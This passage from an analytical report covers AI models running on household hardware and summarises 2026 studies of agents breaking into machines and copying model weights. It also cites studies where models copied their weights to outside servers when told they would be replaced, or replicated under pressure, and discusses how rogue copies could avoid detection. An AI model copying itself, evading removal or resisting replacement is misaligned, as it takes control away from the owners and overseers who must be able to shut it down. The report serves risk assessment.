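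Artificial Analysis (2026) found the same pattern in two models that Thinking Machines released together in July. Inkling Small answered 31% of the factual questions correctly and the larger model 40%, yet Inkling Small scored slightly higher on the ECI, at 150.2 to 148.7. A small model can therefore match a large one on a combined score even when it has much less factual knowledge. Since the number of facts stored per parameter has barely improved, home models may continue to trail in factual knowledge for as long as home hardware has little memory, unless they can look up what they need.

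Published cybersecurity comparisons mostly cover large open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6 to 7 months, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

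Models for home hardware are presumably further behind. Nolan reports that Anthropic researchers studying self-copying expected a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so such a model would be about six months behind it and 10 to 13 months behind the frontier in hacking. This is a forecast. Qwen 3.8 27B nearly equals GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index, but GLM-5.2 did much better than smaller models in Anthropic's self-copying test.

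A model that trails by this much can still do harm. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had already found and fixed the flaws, perhaps with better models, but the attacks would have worked until users installed the fixes.

### Open-weight models that do not fit at home

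The lag of about three months that news reports often give for open models applies to the best open-weight model of any size, not to the best one that runs on a home computer. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. By Raschka's count it was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed model, up from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

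*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 1,500 GB, which would require the memory of 47 top gaming cards or 12 desktops with 128 GB each. At the same precision, Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters need 550 GB, or five of those desktops. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and needs 377 GB, so it would fit on one Apple computer with 512 GB. GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind the frontier on the ECI when it was released.

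For a household, the extra memory helps less than the model sizes suggest. The owner of the Apple machine gets a model with much more knowledge than Qwen 3.8 27B and, judging by the self-copying test, better performance on long tasks, but only a slightly higher overall score. The three-month lag is relevant to a company or a well-funded criminal group that can rent or buy servers. Such a group doesn't need to steal a frontier model if one three months behind is good enough for its purposes.

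### Whether frontier models are growing

The lag in months says little about whether a home computer will ever hold the best model of its day. That also depends on how large the best models become, and their size seems to have fallen after 2023 and then risen again:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Reports that OpenAI has not confirmed |
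| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.2 trillion | Epoch AI's guess, possibly off by a factor of two |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.4 trillion | Epoch AI's guess |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | Published by Moonshot |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 4.7 trillion | Li's estimate, range 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 3.5 trillion | Li's estimate, range 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Published by Moonshot |

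The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. On these figures, OpenAI's models grew about fivefold a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, but only about 1.4-fold a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. If the top of Li's range is right, growth since GPT-4 has been about twofold a year; if the bottom is right, GPT-5.5 is smaller than GPT-4.

Open-weight models give firmer evidence, since anyone can count their parameters. Willison's figures for Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 show that Moonshot's flagship grew 2.8-fold in a year. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai more than doubled the size of its flagship with GLM-5, released in February 2026. These sizes also make the estimates for closed models more believable. Kimi K3 scores 157.3 on the ECI and GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, so GPT-5.5 probably has trillions of parameters too, unless OpenAI uses each one much more efficiently than Moonshot does.

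Mixture-of-experts designs are one reason models have grown. These models use only some of their parameters for each token, so a developer can add parameters that store more knowledge while the computation per token stays about the same. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, and Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists the shift to large mixture-of-experts models and the arrival of Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of accelerators, among the main drivers of progress in 2025. Data centres can spread the weights over many accelerators and share them among thousands of users. For a household, the trend widens the gap in memory even when it reduces the computation needed to run the models.

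Longer training pushes the other way. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of 2022 worked out how many training tokens per parameter give the best model for a fixed training budget. Epoch AI found that recent open-weight models use 20 times as many, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. The effect on size follows from the formula for training computation:

parameters = √(training computation ÷ (6 × tokens per parameter))

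For the same training computation, a model trained on 20 times as many tokens per parameter is about 4.5 times smaller. In a mixture-of-experts model, this applies to the parameters used for each token, and the total can still grow. The number of training tokens per parameter has risen 3.1-fold a year since 2022, so the number of parameters used for each token grows only if training computation rises faster than that.

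The cost of answering questions also limits the size of frontier models. Reasoning models write long answers, which makes each extra parameter used per token more expensive, and high-bandwidth memory is likely to stay expensive. These costs probably explain why GPT-4o was so much smaller than GPT-4, and they could make frontier models shrink again before 2031.

A reasonable middle estimate is that frontier models will grow 1.4-fold a year, the rate between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 on Li's central figure. The low estimate is no growth and the high one is twofold a year. This range excludes the fivefold rate since GPT-4o because that rate starts from an unusually small model, and memory makers could hardly supply enough fast memory to sustain it for five years. Home memory will probably grow by only 8% a year, so even at the middle rate the best model of the day would become harder to run at home,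 but this would not stop home computers from gaining today's abilities.

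## How fast large models run on home devices

A model that fits on a home computer can still be too slow to use. In 2026, a gaming computer with a lot of extra memory can run a model with 284 billion parameters at about 24 tokens a second, several times faster than most people read. Some laptops can run even larger models by reading them from disk, but an ordinary laptop may need several seconds per token.

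### The bandwidth rule

Because a chip has to read every parameter that a token uses, memory bandwidth limits the speed of a single copy:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The RTX 5090 reads its own memory at 1,792 GB a second. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so one with 32 billion parameters at 4 bits reads 16 GB each time:

1,792 ÷ 16 = 112 tokens per second

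The mixture-of-experts model Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B takes up slightly more memory, but it uses only 3 billion parameters per token, or 1.5 GB:

1,792 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1,195 tokens per second

Dense models come fairly close to the speed limit set by memory bandwidth, while mixture-of-experts models fall far short of it. For *Silicon Showdown*, Javat and Kazakov timed models on six Nvidia graphics chips and six Apple chips, averaging three runs that each generated 256 tokens after a prompt of at most 496 tokens. On the RTX 5090, a dense model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each, which reads about 16 GB per token, generated 92 tokens a second. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters, stored at about 6 bits each, generated 151 tokens a second, although its limit is near 800.

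When little data has to be read from memory, other delays matter more, such as choosing which parts of the model to use and fetching them from scattered locations. An Apple M4 Pro ran a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters slightly faster than an M3 Ultra did, even though the M3 Ultra has three times the memory bandwidth. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model that should have run at about the same speed. The mixture-of-experts model was 10% slower on an Apple M2 and 31% slower on a small Nvidia Jetson board.

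### Why data centres get more from each chip

For a single user, a data-centre chip is faster than a home device, but not overwhelmingly so. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) applies the rule to a dense model with 70 billion parameters and estimates 10 to 11 tokens a second on Apple's M4 Max and about 90 on Nvidia's H100.

Data centres gain much more from batching, which means answering many requests at once. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to compute the next token of every request, so total output grows with the number of requests until the chip runs out of computing power or working memory. Batching also works on gaming cards. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) got up to 6,894 tokens a second from an RTX 5090 running a model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits. Javat and Kazakov got 151 from the same model and card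 with one request at a time. The gain shrinks when prompts are long, because the card must process each prompt and keep separate working memory for it. With eight requests of about 8,000 tokens each, the total was 411 tokens a second.

*DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a post by Umans, a company that sells access to the model, reports about 600 tokens a second for one user and 95,000 for a fully loaded server. Few households have enough simultaneous requests to benefit from batching. A rogue copy of a model might, since it could run dozens of agents from one set of weights.

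### When the model is too big for the card

When a model doesn't fit on the graphics card, the usual solution is to keep part of it in the computer's ordinary memory. Llama 3.3 takes 35 GB at 4 bits per weight. If a quarter of it is in memory that the computer reads at 50 GB a second, reading that quarter takes about 0.18 seconds per token, while the card reads the rest in 0.015 seconds. This limits the speed to about 5 tokens a second. Javat and Kazakov measured 2.3 tokens a second, and 46.5 when they shrank the model to about 3 bits per weight so that it fit on the card. The M3 Ultra, which has 96 GB of shared memory, ran the 4-bit version at 13.1 tokens a second.

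In *Capacity over TFLOPS*, Yune, Majeed and Balan (2026) examined whether clinics could run a medical model on ordinary computers without using a graphics card. They tested Gemma 2 27B, a similar general-purpose model, on invented patient records. A desktop with 67 GB of memory took 18 seconds to start writing, then wrote 2.36 tokens a second. An older mobile workstation with 34 GB took 85 seconds to start, then wrote 0.62 tokens a second. The computer must read all 16.65 GB of weights from memory for each token, so at 50 GB a second, a typical rate for such a desktop, the limit would be 3 tokens a second. Yune and colleagues recommend running models without a graphics card for work that can be done overnight.

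Solid-state disks hold far more than memory but are much slower. In *Cacheable by Design?*, Suram (2026) measured speeds of about 448 GB a second for the memory on an older gaming card, 50 for the computer's ordinary memory and 2.4 for its disk. Suram then ran a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, which reads about 12 GB per token, mostly from disk. At 2.4 GB a second, the disk alone allows 0.2 tokens a second. The model ran at 0.13 tokens a second from a cold start and 0.44 once the computer had warmed up. Batching helped little. Running eight requests together raised the cold-start total to 0.19, and running 32 lowered it to 0.09 because they competed for memory.

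Others have run still larger models this way. In *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally*, Willison (2026) reports that Dan Woods ran a 397-billion-parameter model at more than 5.5 tokens a second on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory. Six days later, Willison reported that the same model ran on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second. In *DeepInfer-Mac*, Haorui Li (2026) ran a DeepSeek model with about 750 billion parameters at 0.21 to 0.72 tokens a second on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. Li stored many of the parameters at 2 or 3 bits to fit the model on the disk, and did not establish how much this reduced its quality.

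Normally, a computer running a mixture-of-experts model cannot fetch the next parts of the model until it knows which ones it needs. Predicting them earlier can shorten the wait. In *The Other Half of the Memory Wall*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to choose these parts one token ahead. The model generated about 20 tokens a second using only 3 GiB of memory, and scored within a few points of the original model on average.

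A home computer with a large enough disk could run a stolen frontier model, but too slowly for most purposes. Suppose the model has 5 trillion parameters and uses about 3% of them per token, as Kimi K2 does. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take up 2,500 GB, and the computer would have to read about 80 GB for each token. With a fast disk that reads 7 GB a second, this would take over 11 seconds, though keeping frequently used parts of the model in memory would shorten the time.

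Joining several computers adds memory but usually doesn't make a single copy of the model run faster. Each machine holds some of the model's layers and passes its result to the next, so the machines work on a token one after another. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam (2026), in *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets*, ran a model with 70 billion parameters on four Intel PCs, none of which could hold it alone, at what they call interactive speed for one user. With an 8-billion-parameter model, two PCs generated a total of 44 tokens a second for two users, 1.79 times what one PC generated for a single user, partly because the machines could work on both requests at once. The machines send little data per token, but every transfer adds a delay. With 20 home computers and 50 milliseconds per transfer, the network alone would add about a second per token.

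A small model can reduce this delay by guessing several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) describes another method, compressing the data that the machines exchange. An earlier system, Petals, ran a 176-billion-parameter model on volunteers' graphics cards across the internet at about one token a second.

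### The source of the 24-token claim

In August 2026, Yuchen Jin wrote on X that a gaming PC with an RTX 5090 could run the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash at about 24 tokens a second. Jin compared this with about 2 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B on an RTX 4090 in 2024, and predicted that a gaming PC would run a model as capable as Claude Fable 5 by the end of 2027. Jin cited no source in the post, which Hesam (2026) shared.

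The likely source is *FreeToken* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), published the same month. It reports 22 to 25 tokens a second with the same model, card and number format. Its software keeps recently used parts of the model on the card and the rest in ordinary memory. When a token needs a part that is not on the card, the software either copies it there or has the computer's main processor do the calculation.

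This result is plausible under the bandwidth rule. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, or 6.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. In the tests, about 39% of the parts needed were not on the card. Reading that share at 77 GB a second and the rest at the card's full speed gives a limit of roughly 28 tokens a second.

Yang and colleagues ran the main test on a rented server rather than a gaming PC. The server had an RTX 5090 and 180 GiB of memory, and they restricted its processor to imitate a home computer. They also tested a real desktop with 192 GiB, where a smaller model ran only 4% slower than on the server. The figure of 24 tokens a second is therefore plausible for a real gaming PC with about twelve times the memory of an average home computer. On an older RTX 3090, MindStudio got 10 to 11 tokens a second.

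Jin's comparison also makes hardware progress look faster than it was. Generating a token with Llama 3 70B at 4 bits requires reading 35 GB of weights, over five times as much as with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Much of the twelvefold gain therefore comes from the switch to a mixture-of-experts model, and some of the rest comes from better software.

### A task of one million tokens

An agent that writes one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, takes 11.6 hours at 24 tokens a second. At 0.39 tokens a second, the speed of the 15 television boxes in Anthropic's experiment, it takes about 30 days.

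| Model and device | Tokens per second | Time for one million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 284 billion parameters, data centre (Umans) | 600 | 28 minutes |
| 35 billion, gaming laptop with an 8 GB card (Yang and colleagues) | 39.3 | 7 hours |
| 284 billion, RTX 5090 and 180 GiB of memory (Yang and colleagues) | 24 | 11.6 hours |
| 397 billion, from disk on a 48 GB MacBook Pro (Willison) | 5.5 | 2.1 days |
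| 27 billion, desktop processor (Yune and colleagues) | 2.36 | 4.9 days |
| 26 billion, 15 television boxes | 0.39 | 30 days |
| 750 billion, from disk on a 24 GB MacBook Air (Haorui Li) | 0.21 to 0.72 | 16 to 55 days |
| 5 trillion, from a fast disk (estimate above) | 0.09 | 132 days |

These times cover only writing. Agents also have to read files, web pages and the output of programs, and a long input uses nearly every part of a mixture-of-experts model. Haorui Li's laptop took 145 seconds to read 971 tokens and 309 seconds to read 3,764. If the time kept growing at that rate, the laptop would take about an hour to read 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of some coding sessions in Yang and colleagues' tests. With older software, even their RTX 5090 sometimes took minutes to begin an answer, which is longer than the time limit in some agent programs. With FreeToken, the wait stayed under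 44 seconds.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle for smaller models. The gaming laptop in the table generates more than 33 tokens a second, the median that Yang and colleagues cite for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### Which harms need speed

A model that runs from disk is too slow to be of much use in attacks that depend on speed. A phone scam with a cloned voice needs replies within a second or two. Attackers also need speed to break into a network while its defenders respond, or to exploit a newly patched flaw before users install the patch.

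Fraudulent emails and disinformation require a lot of text, but the work is easy to divide among devices. If an email takes 400 tokens, a computer that writes 24 tokens a second can produce about 5,000 a day. Sixty devices writing 0.39 tokens a second each could produce about as many, and no single email would be urgent.

A self-copying agent has to spread before somebody removes it. Suppose that each attempt to break into another machine takes 100,000 tokens and that a copy survives for 10 days. At 24 tokens a second, a copy can make about 207 attempts, so the population grows if more than 0.5% of them succeed. At 0.39 tokens a second, it can make only three or four attempts, and about 30% must succeed for the population to grow. Slow hardware therefore protects against AI worms much better than against misuse by a person who can wait.

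Slow output is enough for planning a crime, writing malware or searching published code for flaws, if the user is willing to wait. A 5,000-token answer takes about three and a half minutes at 24 tokens a second and about three and a half hours at 0.39. If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, neither delay would stop a determined person. Speed also doesn't matter for a copy of a model that is only stored as a backup until better hardware is available.

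### What an owner might notice

Knoop and Holtmann measured 309 to 390 watts on a busy RTX 5090. Running a model day and night at 350 watts would use about 250 kilowatt-hours a month and add $30 to the bill at their price of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. The heat would keep the fans running, and games would slow down. An owner would probably notice, though they might blame a broken fan or ordinary malware.

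Slower machines are harder to detect because they draw less power. Yune and colleagues estimated that their desktop's processor drew 65 watts and their workstation's drew 28. At that rate, the workstation would take almost 19 days to generate a million tokens and use about 12.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth roughly $1.50. Apple computers also give off less heat for the same work. With a very small model, Javat and Kazakov found that Apple's M3 Ultra generated up to 23 times as many tokens per unit of energy as the RTX 5090.

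New software built for legitimate users also makes rogue copies of a model easier to hide. FreeToken can give up graphics memory when the owner opens a game, and the 3 GiB that Lin and colleagues report would hardly stand out on a computer with 16 GB. A rogue copy could also stop whenever somebody uses the machine. Heat and noise may expose a large model on a busy gaming PC, but probably not a small one on a device that its owner rarely checks.

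## What tests of self-copying models have shown

Small open-weight models can already copy themselves from server to server in the laboratory. In a test from May 2026, a model with 27 billion parameters broke into a badly protected server with a data-centre accelerator and started a working copy of itself there in a third of its attempts. But in the main tests up to October 2026, no model completed the whole process on household devices, and no frontier model copied its own weights.

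### The first tests

International statements on AI safety often list self-replication as a red line for AI systems. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China announced that two open-weight models had crossed it. According to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B made a running copy of itself in 50% of attempts and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%, though stronger models existed at the time. The agents copied both their weights and the software that let them act, and adapted when they ran into errors. In a 2025 test that Air and colleagues cite, the smaller Qwen2.5 32B succeeded in 70% of attempts.

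In these tests, the model already had access to the copy's destination. It only had to move files and start a program, which is routine work for a system administrator. The high success rates are therefore weak evidence of whether a model could get onto someone else's machine.

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025), by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides self-replication into 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover four abilities: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing copies on new machines, and staying on those machines for long periods. The models of early 2025 succeeded at many of the tasks, but Black and colleagues concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. Given ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 families. This measure is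 generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

The models were good at dealing with cloud providers, but weaker at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. The AI Security Institute also cautioned that a model that can do each step might still fail to copy itself. The chance of failure grows with each added step, so a model that completes each of four steps 80% of the time completes all four only 41% of the time.

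As these abilities improved, two leading companies gave them less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic initially listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, then removed it in 2026. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category, so it no longer delays a model's release.

### Palisade's chain of weak servers

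Air and colleagues at Palisade Research were the first to test breaking in and copying as one continuous task. Each run began with a single prompt telling the agent to break into a server and install a full copy of a model there, together with its agent software. No person intervened after that. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The team made more than 1,000 runs and tried 22 wordings of the prompt.

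These are the results for the first server:

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 26 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
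| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

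Much of the public discussion was about the rise from 6% to 81% among Anthropic's models, a trajectory that one expert told Live Science was "genuinely new". The rise took nine months, going by release dates, and is much too large to be luck. In these tests, Claude installed a Qwen model that Palisade gave it, not a copy of itself. Users reach Claude through Anthropic's servers, so it has no access to its own weights. The 81% therefore measures how well a frontier model breaks in and sets up somebody else's model. The installed Qwen model is much less capable of repeating the process, succeeding in only 19% of its own attempts.

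Qwen3.6-27B is the most important model to follow for home hardware because it is small enough to run on a top gaming card and copied itself more often than a sibling with over four times as many parameters. However, the samples are small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%, which overlaps with the range for the larger model. The two models also used different agent software.

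Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and its successor can be compared more directly because they have the same number of parameters and used the same software. The newer model gained full control of the server in 81% of runs, up from 36%, and produced a working copy in 13%, which the older model never did. Better training improved this skill without making the model larger, as it has for other skills.

For most of these models, breaking in was easier than copying. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control in 64% of runs, but the helper agent it started for the copying found the model's files in only 26%. Better agent software might prevent this mundane kind of failure.

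Palisade then tested whether copies could make further copies. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attacked a second server, which had a different flaw, and succeeded in 9% of runs. Copies made there succeeded against a third server in 6% of runs. In another experiment, the team started Qwen3.6-27B once on a rented machine in Canada, and it copied itself to machines in the US, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The run shows that such a chain is possible, but if each step had the 33% success rate of the first test, only about one attempt in 28 would get that far.

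Critics objected mainly to the servers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said that the results might look far less scary in a company with even a medium level of monitoring, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. This is a good reason not to apply the 33% figure to a bank, but a weaker reason to doubt that such an agent could enter neglected household devices, which often have no monitoring.

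The agents were also following instructions to replicate. Air and colleagues distinguish a model's ability to replicate from its tendency to try, and they measured only the ability. The tendency hardly matters when a criminal writes the instructions. Their paper cites two other studies that examined it. In one, more than half of the language models tested tried to replicate when researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them access to a computer cluster. In the other, frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that a new model would replace them.

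Size protects open-weight models less, because an agent can copy them without moving the weights off the first machine. In a minority of successful runs, the agent worked out unprompted that the Qwen weights it had to install were public, and downloaded them from Hugging Face onto the new machine. Air and colleagues saw this most often with Claude Opus 4.6. A defender who watches for huge files leaving the first machine would miss such a transfer.

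### A week on a network of 33 machines

Palisade's agents attacked one prepared server at a time. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) described a test on a whole network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices. Each machine had a type of flaw common in company networks. The researchers released an AI worm on the network 15 times and let it run for seven days each time.

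Most of these machines could not run a language model, so the worm had two forms. On a machine with a suitable graphics processor, it installed a copy of its open-weight model. On weaker machines, it installed only the agent software, which sent its prompts to a model on one of the stronger machines. A cheap device can therefore take part in an attack without storing any model weights.

On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 of them (62%). The longest chain of copies was seven generations, and the average was about five. Guan and colleagues also report that the worm broke into 73.8% of the network, but they calculated that figure by dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 flaws the worm found rather than by the number of machines.

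The worm spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, so its population doubled every 1.6 days on average. Growth was probably faster at first and slowed as the worm ran out of machines to infect. The researchers had planted flaws in the test machines for the worm to exploit, and most machines a worm tried on the open internet would not have such flaws.

The worm also read security notices during the run and used them to exploit three flaws that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended. The 2017 worm WannaCry relied on a fixed method that a single patch could block. An AI worm can try another method if a patch blocks the first, or exploit a new flaw before a company has installed the patch.

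The model ran on a single graphics processor. Guan and colleagues argue that small models already reasoned well enough in earlier tests and did badly mainly because they lacked information. A small model may correctly infer that a server has a certain weakness, then fail because it cannot recall the exact form of a command. The worm's software supplied such details when needed, recorded what the agent discovered, and divided decisions among several specialised prompts. This is direct evidence that looking facts up can make up for some of a small model's poor factual knowledge, at least in hacking, where the facts are in public documents.

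Much of the worm's ability came from software that people had written for it, including tools for moving files and installing the copy. This software does not come with a downloaded model, so Guan and colleagues withheld it and parts of its description. A skilled group could presumably build something similar.

Guan and colleagues also left out anything that would help the worm hide, so the test measured how far it can spread but gave little information about how long it would survive once defenders began looking for it. Removing the machines with graphics processors would also disable the copies on weaker machines, which rely on them to run the model. They stress that removing any single machine would not stop the worm, because several machines hold the model. But a home with one gaming computer and a dozen smart devices may have only one such machine.

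### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

Of the three studies, only *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) dealt specifically with household hardware. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published it on 12 October. William Zhou and Daniel Freeman concluded that small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. They tested three parts of the process separately.

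In one experiment, 15 Android TV boxes, bought for about $55 each ($825 in total), ran the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 at 0.39 tokens a second. Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* reports that the boxes shared one local network and each computed two of the model's layers. The researchers divided up the model themselves, so the experiment showed that the hardware is sufficient but did not test whether the model could find, enter or organise the boxes.

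Zhou and Freeman also considered what a large number of such boxes could do. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, included more than 2 million at its peak, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. In groups of 15, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model, but their total output would only equal that of about 40 H100 accelerators, which together rent for $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. Renting is therefore a better way to get computing power, except for someone who expects the rented servers to be switched off.

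A single cheap device can run a much smaller model faster. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, ran a version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters on a small home computer with 4 GB of memory, where it wrote about 13 tokens a second. The version with 4 billion parameters did not fit alongside the computer's normal work. The smaller version passed six of eight simple checks, but when Saxton told it to control only three listed devices and then asked for the garage light, which was not on the list, it issued the command anyway. A model that makes such mistakes is unlikely to manage a break-in.

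**Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware.** Conventional malware often fails on a device that its author did not plan for. To test whether a small model could adapt, Zhou and Freeman had Qwen3.5-9B install Llama 3.1 8B on nine types of hardware, including a Mac, a gaming card and a small Nvidia board. Qwen got Llama running on eight of them. In another test, small models left notes for later copies of themselves, and Nolan reports that success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The later copies avoided repeating mistakes, though they were no more capable.

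On the TV boxes, the cheapest hardware, a setup directed by a model would take 71 to 150 hours, according to Huxiu's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026). That is enough time to write 100,000 to 210,000 tokens at 0.39 tokens a second. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect a population of this kind to double only every few days.

Those figures allow a rough check of whether *R*, the number of successors each copy produces, would be above 1. Suppose that finding and entering new devices takes no time and never fails:

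*R* = (hours a copy survives ÷ hours per setup) × share of setups that succeed

| How long a copy survives | Slow setups, 45% succeed | Fast setups, 84% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 30 days | 2.2 | 8.5 |

Even under these generous assumptions, the population may die out if somebody removes each copy after ten days. The population grows in every case if copies last a month, and owners rarely check their TV boxes even that often. However, a copy running on 15 boxes has to break into 15 more before it can start another, which would slow growth considerably unless it could reuse its work from one box to the next.

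**Copying from device to device.** Zhou and Freeman rented eight cloud machines, ran Android emulators on them and cut them off from the internet. They put a worm on one machine. It had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a language model running on each. Of the open-weight models they tried as the worm's controller, only GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, completed every step. With that model, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

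Five trials are very few. Four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 38% and 96%.

### The dispute over Anthropic's results

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate the claim in its headline. He objected that the target machines let anyone in without a login, that the researchers' own software started the agents, and that the agents had explicit instructions to spread. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw the post more favourably, as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

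Zhou and Freeman had already conceded part of this, writing that the missing login makes their success rate an upper bound. They added, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

The missing login matters less for this class of device than it would for a company's servers. Criminals took over the 2 million devices in Kimwolf without a language model, so getting in is evidently possible on a large scale. But because of the missing login, the four successes in five trials can't be used to estimate how often the worm would succeed on the internet, where it would meet many devices that it could not enter.

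Because the experiment used explicit instructions, it provides no evidence that a model would spread of its own accord. This limitation has little bearing on malware that somebody builds on purpose.

A more serious problem is that the controlling model, GLM-5.2, ran on a separate server throughout, because the imitated devices were far too small for it. On those devices, GLM-5.2 installed a model with 8 billion parameters, which could not have done its job. Although the worm's program spread, it still depended on GLM-5.2, so switching off that server would have stopped the outbreak.

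Self-replication in the strict sense needs one model that is small enough to run on the devices it enters and able enough to install itself on the next ones. The three studies of 2026 meet this condition to different degrees:

| Test | How the agent got in | Model it installed | Where that model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues, Qwen models | Through one simple flaw | Its own | Servers with data-centre accelerators |
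| Air and colleagues, Claude and GPT models | Through one simple flaw | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Servers with data-centre accelerators |
| Guan and colleagues | Through various common flaws | Its own | Only machines with a suitable graphics processor |
| Zhou and Freeman, eight machines | Through an open port with no login | A model with 8 billion parameters, in place of GLM-5.2 | Cloud machines imitating Android devices |

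Kurtzer is therefore right that Anthropic's test did not show a model replicating itself. Palisade had shown a model doing so five months earlier, on much better hardware.

Qwen3.6-27B completed Palisade's task in a third of its runs, which also seems to contradict Zhou and Freeman's finding that small models fail at the complete task. But Palisade's task was easier. Its agents needed to install a model only once, on ordinary Linux servers with powerful accelerators, the setting for which most AI software is written. Anthropic's agents had to install one several times, on small Android devices. Small models can apparently do the easier task some of the time but not yet the harder one.

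### Whether small models will match GLM-5.2

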